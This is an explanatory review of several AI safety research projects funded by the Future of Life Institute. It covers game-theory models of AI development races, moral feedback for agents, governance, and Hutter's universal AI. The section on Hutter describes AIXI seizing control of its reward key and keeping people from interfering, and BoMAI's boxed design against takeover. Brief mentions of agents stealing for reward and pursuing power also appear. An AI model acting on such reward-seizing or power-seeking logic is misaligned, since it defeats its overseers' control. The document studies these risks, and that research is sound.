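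The results for ad hoc teamwork were less impressive. When the researchers paired each agent with the other types, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps and the next best agent took 48.8, a difference within the margin of error. In a separate test, 45 people watched six short scenes and judged what each cook was trying to do. Their judgements matched Bayesian Delegation better than they matched any of the simpler agents. Because the people only watched, the study did not show whether the agents could cook with a human partner.

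Stone added morality to the problem. An agent can be a very effective teammate and still behave badly, and it is hard to write down every social rule in advance. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2018) gives the example of an agent that gets a million dollars by stealing. A safety rule that only excludes bad results would not stop the agent, because having the money is a desirable result.

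Their solution was M-TAMER, a variant of an older method called TAMER, in which a person trains an agent by giving it positive or negative feedback. TAMER assumes the feedback is about how well the agent does its task. In M-TAMER, human teammates work alongside the agent and give it negative feedback when it does something they consider immoral. Stone hoped the agent would develop an "inner conscience" this way.

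M-TAMER was published under another name. The preprint was first called *Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback as a Framework for Safe Agent Behavior*, which is the title of Stone's grant with "Agent" in place of "Robot". The researchers later renamed the method STAR, for "Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement", and gave it a separate feedback channel for unacceptable behaviour. Alkoby and colleagues published this version as a peer-reviewed conference paper. The work clearly belongs to the same project, but FLI's money can't have paid for much of the original idea, because the preprint dates from September 2018, the month the first payments were due.

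A later paper from Stone's group, *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), mentions FLI, but only in a list of organisations that support his laboratory. The researchers wanted agents to learn from people's facial reactions, so that nobody would have to give feedback on purpose. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost points for crashing. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, but nobody told them that an agent might learn from their reactions.

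The researchers trained a neural network to predict from a viewer's face and head movements whether the taxi had just gained or lost points. They tried it live with ten new viewers, and in nine of the ten sessions the taxi did better than it would have by moving at random. The network also worked to some extent on a different task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. Its ranking of eight attempts by how pleased the viewers looked had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

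Cui and colleagues called the live test preliminary, and it had only ten sessions. The viewers were also reacting to how well the taxi did its job, since that decided their pay. The experiment did not address the harder question of whether an agent could learn from someone's face that it had done something wrong, rather than just unprofitable.

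## What did the projects on AI races, governance and the theory of AGI do?

The other five projects were mostly theoretical. Allan Dafoe and The Anh Han studied the competition between AI developers and the institutions that might govern it. Marcus Hutter, José Hernández-Orallo and James Miller worked on what a general AI system would be like. Han's project is the best documented. His employer, Teesside University, names FLI as the project's funder, lists three papers from the project and dates it from November 2018 to July 2021.

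### Han: when a race needs rules

Han wanted to know when competition would lead AI developers to neglect safety, and which rewards, punishments or agreements could prevent it. He used evolutionary game theory, a way of modelling how strategies spread when people copy successful ones.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues built the basic model and credited FLI's grant. Two teams race to develop a powerful AI system, which takes W steps. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which have a cost, and advance one step, or ignore them and advance s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first team to finish wins a large prize, B, which the teams share if they tie. Both also earn a little from their products along the way. A team that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything.

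The researchers simulated a population of 100 teams that race in pairs. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Every so often, one team compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other team has earned, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy.

If the prize is big enough, the smaller earnings hardly matter and the model becomes simple. Han and colleagues measured earnings per round, so a prize is worth more to a team that wins it sooner. Counting what each of two safe teams earns as 1, the payoffs are:

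| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 1 | 0 |
| An unsafe team earns | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Safety is better for everyone if two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones. This requires 1 > s(1 − p), or **p > 1 − 1/s**.

That is not enough for safety to spread, because an unsafe team always beats a safe one unless it suffers a setback. Suppose half the population is safe, so that each team meets both kinds of rival equally often. Safe teams then earn 1/2 on average and unsafe teams earn 3s(1 − p)/2. Safe teams do better only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or **p > 1 − 1/(3s)**. Above this threshold, in a large population, safe teams are also more likely to take over an unsafe population than unsafe teams are to take over a safe one.

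If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which are also the figures in the paper:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the teams | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows down useful work |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Makes the teams better off |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Little, since teams are already safe |

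At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each. But an unsafe team earns 1.2 against a safe rival, so teams have a reason to defect. In a population that is half safe, unsafe teams earn 0.9 on average and safe ones 0.5. The safe teams copy the unsafe ones until every team earns 0.6.

More competitors make this worse. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. The lower threshold stays at 0.33.

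The results differ if the prize is so far away that teams care mainly about their earnings in each round. By the researchers' formulas, with their usual numbers and no monitoring, safety is better for everyone only if the risk is above 0.5, but teams that start safe and copy their rivals can spread once it is above 0.25. Between these values the teams are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues concluded that policy should encourage them to take risks. This gap disappears if a setback hurts both teams equally.

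### What the model leaves out

The advice against regulating low-risk races considers only the teams in the race, who are the "everyone" in "better for everyone". Han and colleagues also examined setbacks that hurt a team's rivals, but they did not count harm to the public. At a 30% risk of a setback, unsafe racing still has the higher expected payoff in the model, at 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 compared with 1 for safe teams. A company that could lose only its own product might reasonably take that gamble, but it would be a terrible one if the setback were a disaster for people outside the race, which is the main worry about AGI.

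The lower threshold also depends on measuring earnings per round. If the prize were worth the same no matter when a team won it, unsafe development would never be better for the teams as a group, and the upper threshold would be 0.67 at any speed.

The researchers acknowledged other simplifications. Unsafe work might lengthen the race by causing accidents or losing the public's trust. AGI might also require solving several problems, each with its own race. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why competitors may need outside rules than for deciding whether a particular race needs them.

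### Punishment and voluntary agreements

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that punishing unsafe teams could slow them down but could also reduce innovation. Punishing every unsafe team would do harm in races where the risk is low. In several scenarios, rewarding safe teams sped up development while keeping it safe. Han lists this paper on the Future of Life Institute's *The Anh Han* page, where he describes his race models as part of the 2018 grant.

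A regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance to punish only where it helps. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way around this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, again with FLI's support. In their version, teams can agree before the race starts to act safely, and the agreement holds only if both sides accept it. A team that breaks the agreement can be punished by being slowed down, but a team that refuses to sign can't be punished.

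This worked well in the simulations. At low risk, most teams refused to sign and developed quickly, which was the better outcome. At somewhat higher risk, the most successful teams signed, kept their word and punished partners who didn't. They developed unsafely against anyone who refused to sign, so a rival could no longer win easily by refusing. At high risk, teams developed safely without any agreement.

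Without agreements, teams were too cautious at low risk when punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher. When punishment was less efficient, too many teams remained unsafe at medium risk. Agreements reduced both problems. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

But in this model teams can tell when a partner breaks the agreement, and detecting that may be the hardest part in practice. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had warned in their research agenda for this work, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, that countries' sovereignty would make compliance difficult or even impossible to monitor and enforce. They suggested that teams might punish each other by withholding knowledge, damaging a rival's reputation or even launching cyberattacks, but some of these punishments could make a race more dangerous.

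### Unequal competitors

In the basic model, any team can race against any other. In real markets, a few large companies compete with many others, while most firms have few rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), one of the papers on Teesside's list, studies this by placing the teams in networks. Each team raced only against its neighbours and could copy only them.

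A regular grid, in which every team had four neighbours, gave almost the same results as the basic model. In networks with a few highly connected teams, unsafe development was less common under most conditions. The range of risks that required regulation also shrank, but did not disappear when the prize was close.

The researchers then made some of the best-connected teams always act safely. When the prize was close, a few of these teams could lead many others to act more safely, and when the risk was low they did little to slow the rest down. When the prize was far away, one such team among 1,000 was usually enough to make every team act safely. This is helpful if the risk is high, but if the risk is low it would hold back useful work.

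The finding depends on well-connected teams earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of rivals, the results were again close to those of the basic model. The teams differed only in their connections, so the study does not answer the research agenda's question of what happens when some teams are better at developing AI than others.

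### Testing the race on people

FLI later paid for a study of how people behave in such a race. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the study began in May 2023, and earlier research on the subject was mainly theoretical. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

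They analysed the choices of 338 people, whom they had recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random time, after nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead won a prize of 100 units, but the winner could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

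The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were about as likely to act unsafely when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The first result fits the theory poorly, since the two risks lie on either side of the upper threshold. It doesn't refute the theory, because the thresholds describe populations that have had time to copy successful strategies, while these players took part in one short race.

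The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people reacted to their rivals. When the players were level and one had just made a safe choice, an unsafe choice by her rival nearly doubled the odds that she would make an unsafe choice next.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to be unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance and warn that they do not establish cause and effect.

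According to its description, the project would also test punishments, rewards and safety agreements. This experiment included none of them, so the idea of voluntary commitments is still supported only by simulations.

Han has since helped to run the same game with AI players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in races with two to five competitors. Some models could recall the rules but were poor at tracking the race or calculating their expected earnings. Their choices could also change when the researchers presented the same game in a different form. Models that made unsafe choices equally often could still react very differently to their rivals, so the experiment does not show that AI systems in general tend to race.

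### Dafoe: institutions for advanced AI

Han's models leave open who would make and enforce an agreement between real companies or countries. Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme was to study questions of this kind. Its summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), argues that safe AGI will require institutions that do not exist yet and that academics had done very little work on them. The programme had four workstreams:

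- the state of AI research and policy thinking in China
- the changing relationship between governments and AI companies
- whether countries or companies could verify agreements on the development and use of AI
- which properties of AI systems might influence how states choose to govern them

The third of these is the problem that Han's work on commitments takes as solved.

To support his case, Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He did not name the survey, but it was probably the one he had carried out with Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others. He planned to produce academic papers, hold workshops and advise leading AI developers and policymakers.

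The programme moved from Yale to Oxford and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. It already had a team, which supplied a statement for FLI's announcement of the grant, so FLI did not found it. The grant was also small for such a broad plan. It came to $92,000 a year over three years, or $23,000 a year for each workstream, so the programme almost certainly needed other funders.

### Hutter: making an ideal agent safe

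Hutter's Universal AI is a mathematical theory of the most intelligent agent possible. The agent, AIXI, considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could express. It gives simpler explanations more weight, updates the weights as it learns, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The calculation is far too large to run, but researchers can prove theorems about what the agent would do.

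In the Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), Hutter listed four gaps in the theory of universal AI. Its agent, AIXI, does not model itself reliably or explore safely. The theory covers only one agent, and nobody understands well how to give that agent goals that match human values.

The trouble with AIXI's goals comes from its reward. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing a key. AIXI will probably work out that its reward depends on the key and not on the task. If it can seize control of the key and keep people from interfering, it will get more reward than it would by doing the task.

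Exploration is also dangerous because an agent that wants to be sure of finding the best strategy has to keep trying new things. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent certain to approach the best possible performance in the long run will eventually either cause any conceivable event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause that event. The proof assumes that the agent can't count on near-perfect rewards forever.

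*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), a variant of AIXI that avoids both problems in theory. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximizes only its reward for the current session. The session ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can affect the outside world only after that, so taking over the world would not increase the reward it maximizes.

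BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some sessions while the agent learns from them. The probability of such a session is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with limited uncertainty, it has a limited amount to learn and relies on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

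The safety result also holds only eventually. Under one further assumption, which the researchers examined in experiments, the agent learns that changing the outside world cannot increase its reward, but until then it might believe otherwise. BoMAI is as impossible to run as AIXI, and it suits only tasks that an operator can judge before leaving the room.

This is related work, not an output of the grant. Cohen and colleagues credited Open Philanthropy and the Australian Research Council, as they did in the earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Later work on AIXI's difficulty in modelling itself is also related but not an output of the grant. Hutter lists a 2023 paper on Self-AIXI in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*. Self-AIXI is an agent that learns to predict its own actions and becomes as capable as AIXI in the long run. He credits the Australian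 Research Council for that paper and for his 2024 textbook on Universal AI. Hutter now works at both Google DeepMind and the Australian National University.

### Hernández-Orallo and Miller: generality and goals

Hernández-Orallo wanted to measure an AI system's generality separately from its average performance. Suppose one system scores 100 on one task and 0 on nine others, while another scores 10 on all ten. Both average 10, but they would be useful, and dangerous, in very different ways.

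In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, he asked which combinations were safe. A system that can do many things moderately well might be safer than one that does a few things extremely well, or the reverse. He also asked whether developers could make AI more powerful by gradually broadening what it can do, rather than through an explosion in performance. He planned to compare many approaches to AI in this way, from reinforcement learning to systems modelled on the brain.

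Miller, an economist, proposed a guide to utility functions for people who study AGI. A utility function assigns a value to every outcome, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. Economists use utility functions to describe idealised people, and Miller thought they might describe a superintelligent machine even better.

The guide was to examine two ideas central to arguments about AGI risk. According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not narrow the range of goals a system can have, so intelligence alone does not make it benevolent. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, systems with many different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as gaining power. Miller planned to critique the writing on the second idea.

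Miller also wanted to cover preferences that economists seldom study because people rarely have them. An AGI might be able to rewrite its own utility function, or it might value each additional unit of something more than the last. If its utility were the square of its resources, it would prefer a 50% chance of 20 units (an average utility of 200) to a certain 10 units (a utility of 100), even though both options give it 10 units on average. He also planned to ask which utility functions alien superintelligences might have if they exist, given that we have seen no sign of them.
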